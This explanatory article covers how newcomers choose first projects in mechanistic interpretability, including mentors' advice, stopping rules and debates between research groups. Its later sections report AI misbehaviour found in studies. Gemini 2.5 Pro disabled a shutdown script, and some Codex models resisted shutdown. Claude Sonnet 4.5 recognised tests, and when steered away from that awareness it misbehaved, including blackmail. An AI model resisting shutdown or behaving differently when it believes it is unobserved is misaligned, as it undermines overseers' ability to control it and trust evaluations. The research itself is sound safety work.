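# What separates productive from dead-end first projects in mechanistic interpretability

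## What a first project looks like and how its success can be judged

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this work with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared mechanistic interpretability on the podcast AXRP to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. The compiled program already runs, and the task is to work out what algorithm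 it uses.

Many people enter mechanistic interpretability through a small original research project lasting between a weekend and a few months. Some of these projects found facts about networks that other researchers later used. Others produced a finding about one model and one set of prompts, and an unknown number produced nothing. Explaining the difference requires defining a few terms and agreeing on what counts as success.

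### Inside a transformer

Most of the work studies language models that are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("nappies" is split into two). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector through a series of layers. At the end it converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It writes a paragraph by repeating this procedure for each new token.

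Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head computes a weight for each token it can draw on, then copies across a mix of their information in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately and transforms what is there; retrieving stored facts seems to be one of its jobs. Neither part overwrites anything. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as a plain sum:

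vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call any value a model computes along the way an activation. Transformers are convenient to study because every part adds its contribution to this shared total, so a researcher can separate out one contribution, delete it, or put in something new.

Induction heads, a well-known early finding, show what an explanation can look like. After the sequence A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head writes each token's identity into the position after it, so the position holding C also holds a record of B. A second head, the induction head, uses that record to find C and predict it as the next token. The two heads form a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular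 behaviour.

### The usual tools

Activation patching tests whether a component matters. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. A large shift is direct evidence that the model uses that activation for that answer.

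A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model's later layers use it.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. It takes little compute to make and needs no retraining. Readers build one in the exercise below.

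Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better ones. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally has one meaning. Beginners rarely need to train their own, since research groups have published SAEs for several open models.

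An attribution graph shows which of these features were active on a single prompt and how strongly each one contributed to later features and to the predicted token. Researchers usually compute it on a simplified stand-in for the model, so it can miss part of the real mechanism.

In black-box prompting, the researcher rewords the prompt or edits the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, without examining the model's internals. This is often the fastest way to rule out a bad hypothesis. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a page describing the research Nanda currently supervises, treats black-box prompting and the study of internals as equally valid, with the choice depending on the problem.

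### One exercise in steps

A good beginner's exercise is to make a happiness steering vector for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that is small enough to run on a laptop.

1. Ask a larger language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run all 64 through GPT-2 Small and record the residual stream at a middle layer. Leave out the first token of each prompt, because its activations are often abnormally large and would distort the average.
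3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a single vector, *v*.
4. Give the model some neutral openings to continue. While it writes, add *αv* to the residual stream at the same layer, where *α* is a number that sets the strength. Try many values: a small *α* may change nothing, and a very large one tends to wreck the text.
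5. Have the larger model rate each continuation for happiness, and compare the ratings with those for *α* = 0.

If the ratings rise with *α*, the student has evidence that this direction influences the mood of the text. That is more than a probe could establish, because the student changed *α* and saw the ratings change.

This is still a fairly weak result. The happy prompts may have been mostly about weddings and the sad ones about funerals, in which case *v* may represent the topic as much as the mood. A random vector of the same length might also have shifted the ratings, and a cheerful opening sentence in the prompt might have worked better than any vector. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a steering direction found on one model, task or set of texts may fail on another, and that steering that works may be acting on several features at once. So even a clean success doesn't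 show how GPT-2 Small computes mood. The student can turn each of these doubts into an experiment, and running those experiments starts to turn the exercise into a project.

### From a few days to three months

The smallest projects take one to five days. The newcomer typically repeats a published result and then tries it on a different model or concept, and nobody expects a paper to come of it. Application tasks are about the same size. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked candidates in 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. A hackathon entry also takes a weekend or so, but usually a small team does it, often on a theme the organisers picked.

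Fellowship projects are at the other end of the range. MATS, a fellowship programme, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about three months, and its next cohort runs for 12 weeks from January 2027. In Nanda's part of the programme, participants move from shorter projects to longer ones. The 2025 applicants who did well on the short task went on to a five-week phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a full-time two-week sprint in pairs. The best sprints led to 12 weeks of work on a paper.

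The newcomer picks the question in an application task, but in a fellowship the mentor usually has a large say. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, the page for another interpretability mentor, describes project selection as the mentor talking through ideas with the newcomer. This matters for any argument about choosing well, because the beginner may not have chosen the question behind a successful fellowship paper.

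### Four tests of success

Holding a three-day exercise to the standard of a conference paper would be unreasonable. Four tests cover the range of first projects, three about the result and one about the person doing the work.

**Does the result hold on other models, tasks and prompts?** Induction heads are the standard example of a result that did. Nanda said on AXRP that he and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first found the circuit in two-layer models with no MLPs, then found induction heads in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. A beginner can run a modest version of this test in a day by paraphrasing the prompts and repeating the experiment on a second model, and many findings fail it.

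One way to judge a project is by whether other people reuse the work. In 2026, Barez and colleagues were still using induction heads as a worked example in separate chapters on features, circuits and training. But reuse takes time to appear, and it is a noisy signal. A method can spread because it is fashionable or because its code is easy to run, and researchers can build on a wrong result for a long time before someone checks it.

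**Does it predict the effect of a new intervention better than a baseline does?** *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This test follows from that definition. The researcher predicts what will happen when they change something they have not yet touched, then compares the prediction with that of a baseline, the simplest reasonable alternative method. For a claimed circuit, Barez and colleagues recommend removing its components and comparing the damage with the damage from removing equally many components at random. If the two are similar, the circuit explains very little. They also complain that many published methods have not been tested this way.

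One way to judge a first project is by what the researcher learned from it. This may be a technical skill, such as catching a bug that produces a false result. It may also be some research taste, the judgement needed for open-ended decisions such as which problem to take up and when to drop it.

From here on, a productive project is one whose result clearly passes at least one of the first three tests. An isolated finding is a result that may well be true of one model, task or set of prompts but supports no wider conclusion.

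As a plain exercise, the happiness vector would normally fail the first three tests. It describes one small, old model, nobody is waiting to reuse it, and it has predicted nothing that a cheerful opening sentence would not. But the student who made it has learned to record and edit activations, to distrust the first token, and how much depends on *α*. The project therefore passes the fourth test, which is arguably the only one that matters for an afternoon's work.

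Nanda says he designed his application task to be worth the time whatever the outcome, and that some unsuccessful applicants told him it had convinced them to pursue a research career. His account relies on what some people chose to tell him, so it is evidence that such cases exist but not of how common they are. It has also become harder to judge from a write-up how much someone has learned. Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use language models for their research, and allows them for both code and prose. This is sensible preparation for the job, but it makes a polished document weaker evidence of what its author can do.

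### The projects nobody sees

Projects that newcomers abandon in the second week mostly leave no record. Lessons drawn only from published projects are therefore subject to survivorship bias, because they ignore the projects that were never published.

Published papers alone can mislead readers about which kinds of first project tend to succeed. Suppose 100 newcomers start projects. Eighty extend a published paper, and eight of those succeed. The other twenty investigate some odd behaviour they noticed in a model, and four of those succeed. Anyone who reads the twelve resulting papers will see twice as many extensions as investigations and may conclude that extending a paper is more likely to succeed. But the extensions succeeded 10% of the time and the investigations 20%. Readers can't see these rates because nobody publishes a list of the 88 failures.

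Real figures have the same gap. MATS reports more than 215 papers from over 630 researchers, but no matching count of projects begun and dropped. The people behind those papers had also been through a selection process. Nanda planned to admit about 32 applicants to the first phase of his 2025 round and about eight to the second, choosing partly for good judgement about problems, and those eight then got a weekly meeting with him. If their papers turn out well, the reason may be the question they worked on, the selection or the supervision, and success stories alone are not enough to separate the three.

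Researchers also filter results within a project. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's standing problems. Papers often report examples on which a method works well and may leave out the failures. A beginner who copies the approach of an impressive paper may be copying only a small part of what the researchers tried.

Published findings are better evidence of what lasts, because other people can test them on new models and against new baselines. When a finding fails these tests, they often publish that too.

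## What mentors advise, and how their earlier lists of starter problems have aged

Neel Nanda has probably written the most detailed public advice on first projects, in a guide for newcomers that he last updated in September 2025. He advises beginners to start research early and treat their first few projects as practice. He is also one of the few mentors whose past advice outsiders can check. In 2022 and 2023 he published 200 open problems for newcomers, and by 2025 he was steering people away from some of the areas those problems came from.

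### A month of basics, then research

Nanda allows at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, for the basics. By the end he expects a beginner to have written a small transformer from scratch and to be able to code activation patching and linear probes on a model such as GPT-2 Small. They should also know how to use a pre-trained SAE. He thinks people with academic backgrounds often make the mistake of reading papers for months before they write any code. Someone with a project finds out quickly which gaps in their knowledge matter.

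Nanda next recommends two to four weeks of mini-projects, which he calls throwaway projects, lasting one to five days each. After each one, he asks beginners to spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what went wrong and what they would do differently. The projects don't need an original question or a public write-up. He also warns that people may spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is, which he considers normal.

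After that, beginners work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint they decide whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to move on unless the project is going very well. A project therefore runs long only if they repeatedly choose to continue it. He wants people to wait until this stage to think hard about originality and publish what they find.

The order of these stages depends on how quickly people get feedback. A programmer finds most bugs within minutes or hours, but it takes weeks to learn whether dropping a research direction was right, and months to learn whether a project idea was good. A beginner who insists on learning to choose questions first will get perhaps three or four lessons in a year.

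Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" on the choice of question by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for an idea. They can then practise running and interpreting experiments before they have learned to choose good questions, the skill that takes longest to learn. He has also noticed that novices often become confident in their own ideas well before they can recognise a bad one. He doesn't mind if this happens once or twice, since they can learn from being badly wrong about a three-day project without losing much time.

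### Extending a paper or exploring something odd

One of the two kinds of mini-project Nanda suggests is an extension, in which the beginner repeats a published result and then tests how far it holds. One of his examples is the finding that a chat model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in its activations. Repeating this on a new model is fairly easy because the beginner can reuse the original prompts. Applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder because it requires building a new dataset. Nanda also suggests taking probes that detect whether a statement is true, training them on a more recent model, and looking for statements that fool them.

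In an exploration, the beginner starts with a model or a behaviour but no particular hypothesis. They might use Neuronpedia, a website that produces attribution graphs, to guess how the small model Gemma 2B reached an answer, then reword the prompt to test the guess. They might also study models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

The "taboo" models, which researchers have trained not to reveal a secret word, may be the best of these for a first attempt. The beginner tries as many methods as possible to find the word and can then check the answer. Most explorations offer no such check, so a beginner can finish one with a satisfying explanation but not know whether it is true.

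Nanda wants people to try both exploratory and focused projects, partly because exploration is less familiar to many of them. Three months later, his team at Google DeepMind was more cautious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that curiosity-driven projects can be harder than focused ones and need more research taste. As a compromise, the team often advises early-career researchers to pick a provisional measurable task, explore it for a few days, and then keep or change it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if they apply to projects of different lengths, since wasting three days on a mini-project matters far less than wasting two months, which is most of a fellowship.

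### When to stop

Both Nanda and his team put numbers on when to give up.

| Situation | Advice |
|---|---|
| About to run an experiment that takes over 30 minutes | Stop and look for a faster way to get the same information |
| Two hours of a mini-project without learning anything | Try another approach; after two or three failed approaches, feel free to pick another problem |
| Five hours of a longer project without learning anything new | Probably try a different approach |
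| Two days of a longer project without learning anything new | Seriously consider a different project |
| End of a one- to two-week sprint | Move on unless the project is going very well |
| Two weeks of open-ended exploration (DeepMind's target) | Drop the direction if nothing suggests it is working; allow at most one extension, with its own time limit |

The limits refer to time without learning, which is different from time without success. Suppose a student wants to know where a small model represents sarcasm. They train a probe on every layer, and none does better than chance. The student has still learned something. If they then spend two hours adjusting the probes' settings and get the same result each time, they have learned almost nothing, and it is time to try something else, such as asking the model which of twenty sentences are sarcastic. If it can't identify them, it may not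 represent sarcasm at all.

Google DeepMind's team adds that people should set the time limit before they start and, when they reach it, talk to someone outside the project. They should then look for an objective check on their findings. Correctly predicting the effect of a new intervention is enough. The team accepts that two weeks is an ambitious target and that the right period depends on how long experiments take and how many people are involved.

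No study seems to have compared these limits with shorter or longer ones. The limits are based on what experienced supervisors have seen, and the DeepMind team believes that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work. This is plausible, but supervisors are more likely to notice when researchers persist too long than when they quit too early, because they see projects drag on for months but rarely find out what an abandoned project would have produced with another three weeks.

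The limits also require a beginner to judge whether they are learning, which is hard while working on a project. Nanda says that pressing his MATS scholars to change direction is one of the most valuable things he does for them. Someone without a mentor benefits more from the calendar limits than the hourly ones, because anyone can tell that two weeks have passed. But Nanda also warns that people who change projects whenever they get stuck never learn how to get unstuck.

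The hour figures date from September 2025, and AI coding tools have improved a lot since then. A beginner can now try much more in an afternoon, so two hours without learning anything is probably a worse sign than it was then.

### Common errors

Many beginners spend too long looking for the best project and then become attached to the one they choose. Nanda tells them that their first choice was probably bad and that they should move on once they stop learning much. A related mistake is spending a week on one strange detail, such as an attention head that responds only to semicolons. He suggests setting a timer every hour or two and asking whether they are still making progress.

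Other beginners choose methods that need too much compute or are too complicated. Nanda advises them to avoid training cross-layer transcoders, the large networks used to build some attribution graphs, and to avoid extending highly technical papers. Beginners have fewer chances to find mistakes when experiments are slow. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. His team recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate.

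Missing baselines are a more serious problem, because they can make a worthless result look good. A beginner may show that a steering vector makes a model more polite and stop there. Nanda would ask whether the vector works better than adding "be polite" to the model's instructions, and whether the beginner put as much effort into wording the instructions as into the vector. His cautionary example is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors believed it worked through a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Later researchers replaced that direction with a random one and got equally good results.

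Novices also overlook dull explanations. For example, deleting the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small ruins the model's performance on almost everything, so a beginner who deletes it and sees the behaviour they are studying disappear has learned nothing specific about that behaviour.

Finally, Nanda tells people to be more suspicious of a result when it is exciting. His reasoning is Bayesian. As an invented example, suppose half of a beginner's 100 results are true, and that 10% of the true results and 40% of the false ones are exciting. Five of the exciting results are then true and twenty are false, so an exciting result is only 20% likely to be true, compared with 50% for results in general. Nanda is suspicious of his own work too, and says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

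### What became of the 200 problems

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sorts its suggestions into nine areas. He was then working independently and, according to AXRP, producing resources to help build the field. The easiest problems included explaining how a small transformer sorts a list of numbers. In a talk from the same period, he recommended algorithmic tasks like this to people who had never done such research.

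His 2025 guide has a section on fads, which he describes as lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limits and lose people's interest. Newcomers who learn from older papers may not realise that interest has faded. He names three: interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, finding circuits by intervening on a model's components, and making incremental improvements to SAEs. The first two were whole areas of his own earlier list, and most of the SAE work came after it.

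The table compares the nine areas with what Nanda and his team wrote in 2025. Superposition, in the fourth row, is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

| Area of the 200 problems | Did Nanda later call it a fad? | His reason, or what he and his team now recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | Not by name | The DeepMind team holds work on tiny models to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones |
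| Circuits in real language models | Yes, if finding the circuit is the whole project | Finding a circuit rarely led to deeper insight, and there are already many examples |
| Algorithmic problems | Yes | Researchers know that some of these models are interpretable, and the models are too artificial for finer details to generalise |
| Superposition | No | The DeepMind team cites it as a topic that has stayed relevant for years |
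| Training dynamics | No | The team recommends comparing models before and after fine-tuning |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | No | Both recommend using language models to do interpretability research |
| Image models | No | No specific recommendation |
| Reinforcement learning | No | The team looks for odd behaviour in records of language models' reinforcement learning |
| Learned features in language models | Only incremental work on SAEs | New papers of this kind no longer taught researchers much; SAEs remain useful for exploring an unfamiliar behaviour |

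Nanda's complaint about algorithmic tasks is essentially that they have already served their purpose. When he worked out how a small transformer adds numbers, many machine learning researchers thought it was hopeless to look for algorithms inside a neural network, so one clear success was informative. A fiftieth success on a slightly different task changes very little. This is an unusual kind of dead end, and it matters for anyone who reads old papers for inspiration, because copying a project may be a poor choice even if the original was excellent.

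Nanda's criticism of circuits is harsher. Researchers would identify a small set of attention heads and layers that a model needed for a task, but often had no obvious next step. Many of these components do several unrelated jobs, so a list of the important ones doesn't explain what they compute. Nanda still thinks beginners should learn the techniques, but he now expects a project to use the circuit it finds to show something deeper and less obvious about the model.

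He admits that his verdict on SAEs is the most controversial of the three. He also counts his own study of addition and some of his SAE papers among the fads, so the categories are unlikely to be self-serving. Tan (2024) had already taken a similar view of toy tasks in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, writing that explaining modular addition was interesting only to the extent that the insights and techniques carried over to higher-level reasoning.

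Still, Nanda judges these areas by whether they will help make advanced AI safe, and a reader who cares more about basic science could reasonably disagree with him. Some researchers also remain interested in tiny models. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, presented a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. Nanda also tells beginners not to worry about fads during their throwaway projects. A model that sorts lists is still a good subject for a three-day project, though a much riskier one for a paper.

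### How many did people solve?

There seems to be no published tally. The nearest thing is a public tracker that one reader of the list built so that people could find problems easily and avoid duplicating each other's work, as *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* explains. *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, the tracker itself, has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem or would like to. The first 90 entries cover three of the nine areas, apart from a few algorithmic problems about the board game Othello. Counting the entries with finished work gives the following:

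| Area | Problems counted | Finished work listed |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 |
| Algorithmic problems | 29 | 9 to 11 |

The total is 15 to 17 out of 90, because two entries are ambiguous. This is a poor measure of how many problems people solved. The tracker relies on volunteers to report their work, and a researcher who published a relevant paper may never have heard of it. But the finished work also includes a hackathon entry and a student's final project that offers only a partial solution. One explanation of how a transformer adds numbers counts towards two problems. One of these is to explain how larger models add two-digit numbers, yet the work listed for it also includes two posts about a toy transformer that subtracts.

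People reported more success with algorithmic problems than in any other area, especially with the seven easiest, of which four or five have finished work. Nanda later stopped recommending this kind of problem, and its simplicity probably explains both facts. A small model that sorts lists is quick to train, and the researcher knows the right answer to every input, so the project is likely to be finished. But the same simplicity makes it doubtful that the explanation will apply to a model that writes essays. A beginner who picks the project they are most likely to finish may therefore produce a result that few other people need.

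The tracker is also evidence that people keep using lists after their authors have moved on. People were still signing up for problems in April and May 2025, a few months before Nanda published his warning about fads. One of them chose five-digit addition and subtraction, although the tracker already linked to an explanation of addition.

These problems may have done more for the people who attempted them than for the field. Bart Bussmann signed up for one of the seven easiest in May 2023. In 2025, Nanda thanked him and seven others for feedback on his guide. One case can't show that the exercise helped Bussmann, but it suggests that a project in an area later seen as a fad can still be a reasonable way into the field.

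### The newer lists

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published more than 45 project ideas in 2024. Two of its researchers, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, then led the 2025 review of open problems from which the previous section took its definition of understanding. Sharkey and colleagues number more than two dozen and come from companies, universities and non-profits. In their abstract, they call for better methods, a clearer idea of how to use them towards particular goals, and work on the field's social and technical challenges. The review surveys the field, and a beginner would need help to turn most of it into a two-week project. Nanda, one of its co-authors, recommends it as a quick overview but warns newcomers not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers wrote their own sections.

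Google DeepMind's team published its own list of directions in December 2025, alongside its argument for proxy tasks. Most of the suggestions start from something that a large, modern model does:

- explaining why a model took a seemingly harmful action, and in particular whether it was scheming or confused
- building cheap probes that detect misuse or deception while a model is running
- studying reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer
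- comparing two versions of a model to find out what a round of training changed
- searching large collections of model outputs for unusual behaviour
- building AI agents that carry out interpretability research themselves.

A beginner can do some of this. For example, a student can measure how much one sentence matters in a model's chain of thought. They have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer. If the model is right 40 times in the first case and 85 in the second, the sentence probably contains an important step. The student doesn't need access to the model's activations for this, although they might then look inside the model to find out how it produced that sentence.

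In the 200 problems of 2022 and 2023, Nanda mostly asked what a particular neuron, head or small network was doing, while in 2025 his team mostly asked why a capable model behaved as it did. This is partly because the models changed. Earlier ones rarely did anything that looked like scheming, and few researchers had a reasoning model to study.

It is too early to know how well the newer list will age, but recommendations can weaken quickly. In September 2025 Nanda encouraged newcomers to work on attribution graphs, which he thought still left useful work to do. By December his team was explaining that such methods implicitly assume a small number of consecutive steps, whereas a reasoning model may take about 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens. The team still considers the graphs useful where they are easy to make. A newcomer who plans a three-month project around a list should check its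 date and ask someone active in the area what has changed.

Nanda himself doesn't seem to have changed his approach in 2026, since the MATS page on the work he now supervises is just as flexible about methods.

### Where other mentors differ

Jack Lindsey, who leads a team of five at the AI company Anthropic, offers the clearest alternative, which Google DeepMind's team describes with his help. His group takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands what is going on. He finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he worries about focusing on them too much.

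One of his MATS projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character. They might well have stopped too early under a strict two-week limit. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a measurable task from the start.

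The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey can work this way because he has excellent research taste and early access to new models that hardly anyone has studied. Almost any direction may turn up something new in such models. Most beginners have neither advantage, so the time limit seems the safer default for them. They can partly make up for the lack of early access by studying an open model soon after its release or a strange behaviour that hasn't yet attracted much attention.

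Other differences are about emphasis. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvement before they can give deeper insights. The DeepMind team wants researchers to develop a new method only after simple ones have failed on a specific task. Nanda put his name to both documents, so the disagreement can't be very sharp, but a mathematically minded beginner would choose different projects depending on which one they followed. Arthur Conmy, Nanda's colleague at DeepMind, chooses projects in conversation with each newcomer, so any public list matters less.

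Academics may also count different things as success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, defends the field by pointing to improvements in AI models. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. By that standard, a result from a tiny network can count as a success without revealing anything about a large model's goals. Nanda, who doesn't have a PhD, warns that pressure to publish can discourage academics from admitting the limits of their work. He still thinks the choice of supervisor matters more than the choice between university and industry.

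One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that choosing projects by their expected usefulness steers people away from important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory. The DeepMind team grants that this might be true and says its members disagree about how much open-ended work to do.

Where the DeepMind post, Nanda's guide and the 2025 review agree on the standard advice, they amount to fewer than three independent opinions, because the people behind them overlap. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists eight authors for the DeepMind post, including Nanda and four people who had given him feedback on his guide three months earlier (Conmy, Chughtai, Josh Engels and Callum McDougall). Nanda, Conmy and Chughtai also co-wrote the 2025 review. The DeepMind team credits several people outside the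 AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, with making similar arguments earlier. That is some evidence that the views extend beyond one circle, although Shlegeris and Casper were writing about research in general, not about what a beginner should do in the first two weeks.

Nanda's own career is weak evidence for his advice. He told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, and that he joined the field when it was exciting but tiny, so he could become one of its most experienced people very quickly. Newcomers in 2026 don't have that opportunity. His experience supervising other people's projects is more relevant to them, and most of his advice about stopping is based on it.

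## Where researchers disagree about which questions lead to general understanding

In December 2025 mentors began arguing publicly about their differences. On 1 December Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and now worked on practical safety problems. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal on 5 December, and David Bau, who runs a university interpretability lab, defended curiosity on 9 December. They all want findings that hold beyond one model, but they disagree about which questions lead to such findings.

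### Google DeepMind: start from a larger goal

The team changed its mind largely because of its experience with SAEs in 2024. It had hoped SAEs would turn any activation into a list of readable features. It spent months improving a standard score for how accurately an SAE can rebuild a model's activations from only a few features, but nobody could say what a given amount of error meant for understanding the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

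The team learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks. It predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did badly at removing knowledge from models, though they were good for suggesting ideas when researchers didn't know what they were looking for.

The team concluded that researchers need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger goal. Building one takes several steps:

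1. Decide how the work could help make advanced AI safe. For example, developers need to know how a future model will behave before they release it.
2. Choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. Here it might be to stop models from acting differently during tests.
3. Find a current model that has this problem and try to remove it. This is the proxy task.
4. Ask whether success would really make you more confident of reaching the North Star. If it wouldn't, choose another task.
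5. Try cheap methods first, such as prompting and steering, and design a new method only if they fail.

Simple methods can be enough to explain a model's behaviour. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was simply confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. This explanation may not cover every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarification.

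A proxy task can also test understanding if it involves predicting the effect of a new intervention. The team is stricter about baselines when the contribution is a method, because a new method has to beat simpler ones. Someone explaining a behaviour mainly needs a prediction that could easily have failed.

The main danger is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people optimise for it. The DeepMind team imagines a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test set of such admissions but miss any model that lied more carefully. The reviewer in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the team's change of direction but thinks this risk affects the whole approach. DeepMind recommends that researchers keep challenging their own results, test them on different data, and replace the task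 once it no longer tracks the larger goal.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The Google DeepMind team's leading example comes from Anthropic. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions against the wishes of its developers or users, was 0% in tests, but the model was very good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

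The full results in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety, are less clear-cut. The researchers wrote 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all of them, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

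The researchers then collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers reran the scenarios while steering the model away from each direction in turn.

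All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but only some made it misbehave. The highest misbehaviour rate was 8–9%, and most directions produced 5% or less. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour, which counts against the explanation that any strong steering makes a model behave badly.

The effect depended heavily on the test:

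| Test | Model mentioned testing, before steering | Misbehaved before steering | Misbehaved after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% is therefore roughly the highest rate from 14 attempts on the most responsive of these tests. It doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The directions may have carried some information about ethics as well as testing, or the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic thinks the ethics explanation is less likely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Even at its worst on these scenarios, the steered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering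 (about 11%).

These results also show how easily a proxy task can mislead. A beginner who had chosen "stop the model mentioning tests" as the task would have counted all 14 directions as successes, even though some may have stopped the model from writing about the test without changing whether it recognised the test.

DeepMind also concludes from the work that a single pair of prompts did as well as anything from years of work on SAEs. That seems fair, but the experiment was not a strict comparison. Anthropic didn't scale the two kinds of vector to the same length, and in longer simulated conversations one SAE feature and one prompt pair both stood out.

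Steering also didn't solve the wider problem of models recognising tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's report on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model recognised the tests so often that the company didn't trust the results to reflect real situations.

### Jack Lindsey: follow the interesting behaviour

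DeepMind uses the Sonnet work as an example of a focused project, but Lindsey's group says it didn't begin as one. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it resorted to blackmail more often in tests. No one would have chosen that as a goal, and aiming for it would have spoiled the result, because the rate of misbehaviour is informative only if researchers choose the steering for other reasons. The group didn't fully meet this condition, since they tuned the steering strength partly to make its effects visible.

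A good argument for curiosity is that someone who fixes a measurable task at the start will look mainly at what they already know how to measure. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, a podcast interview with his father, Lindsey (2026) said his team studies things like personality traits, emotional reactions and introspection. Few of these have an existing test, and a hastily designed one might measure the wrong thing. In the project on the Assistant character, the researchers eventually tested whether strengthening the direction they had found made the model harder to manipulate, a test nobody could have proposed before they found it.

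DeepMind again replies that most people lack Lindsey's taste and early access to new models. Lindsey said on the podcast that other people could in principle use the same methods on an open model. They could then examine the model's internals as he does, but they still wouldn't have early access to new models.

### Leo Gao: understand small systems completely

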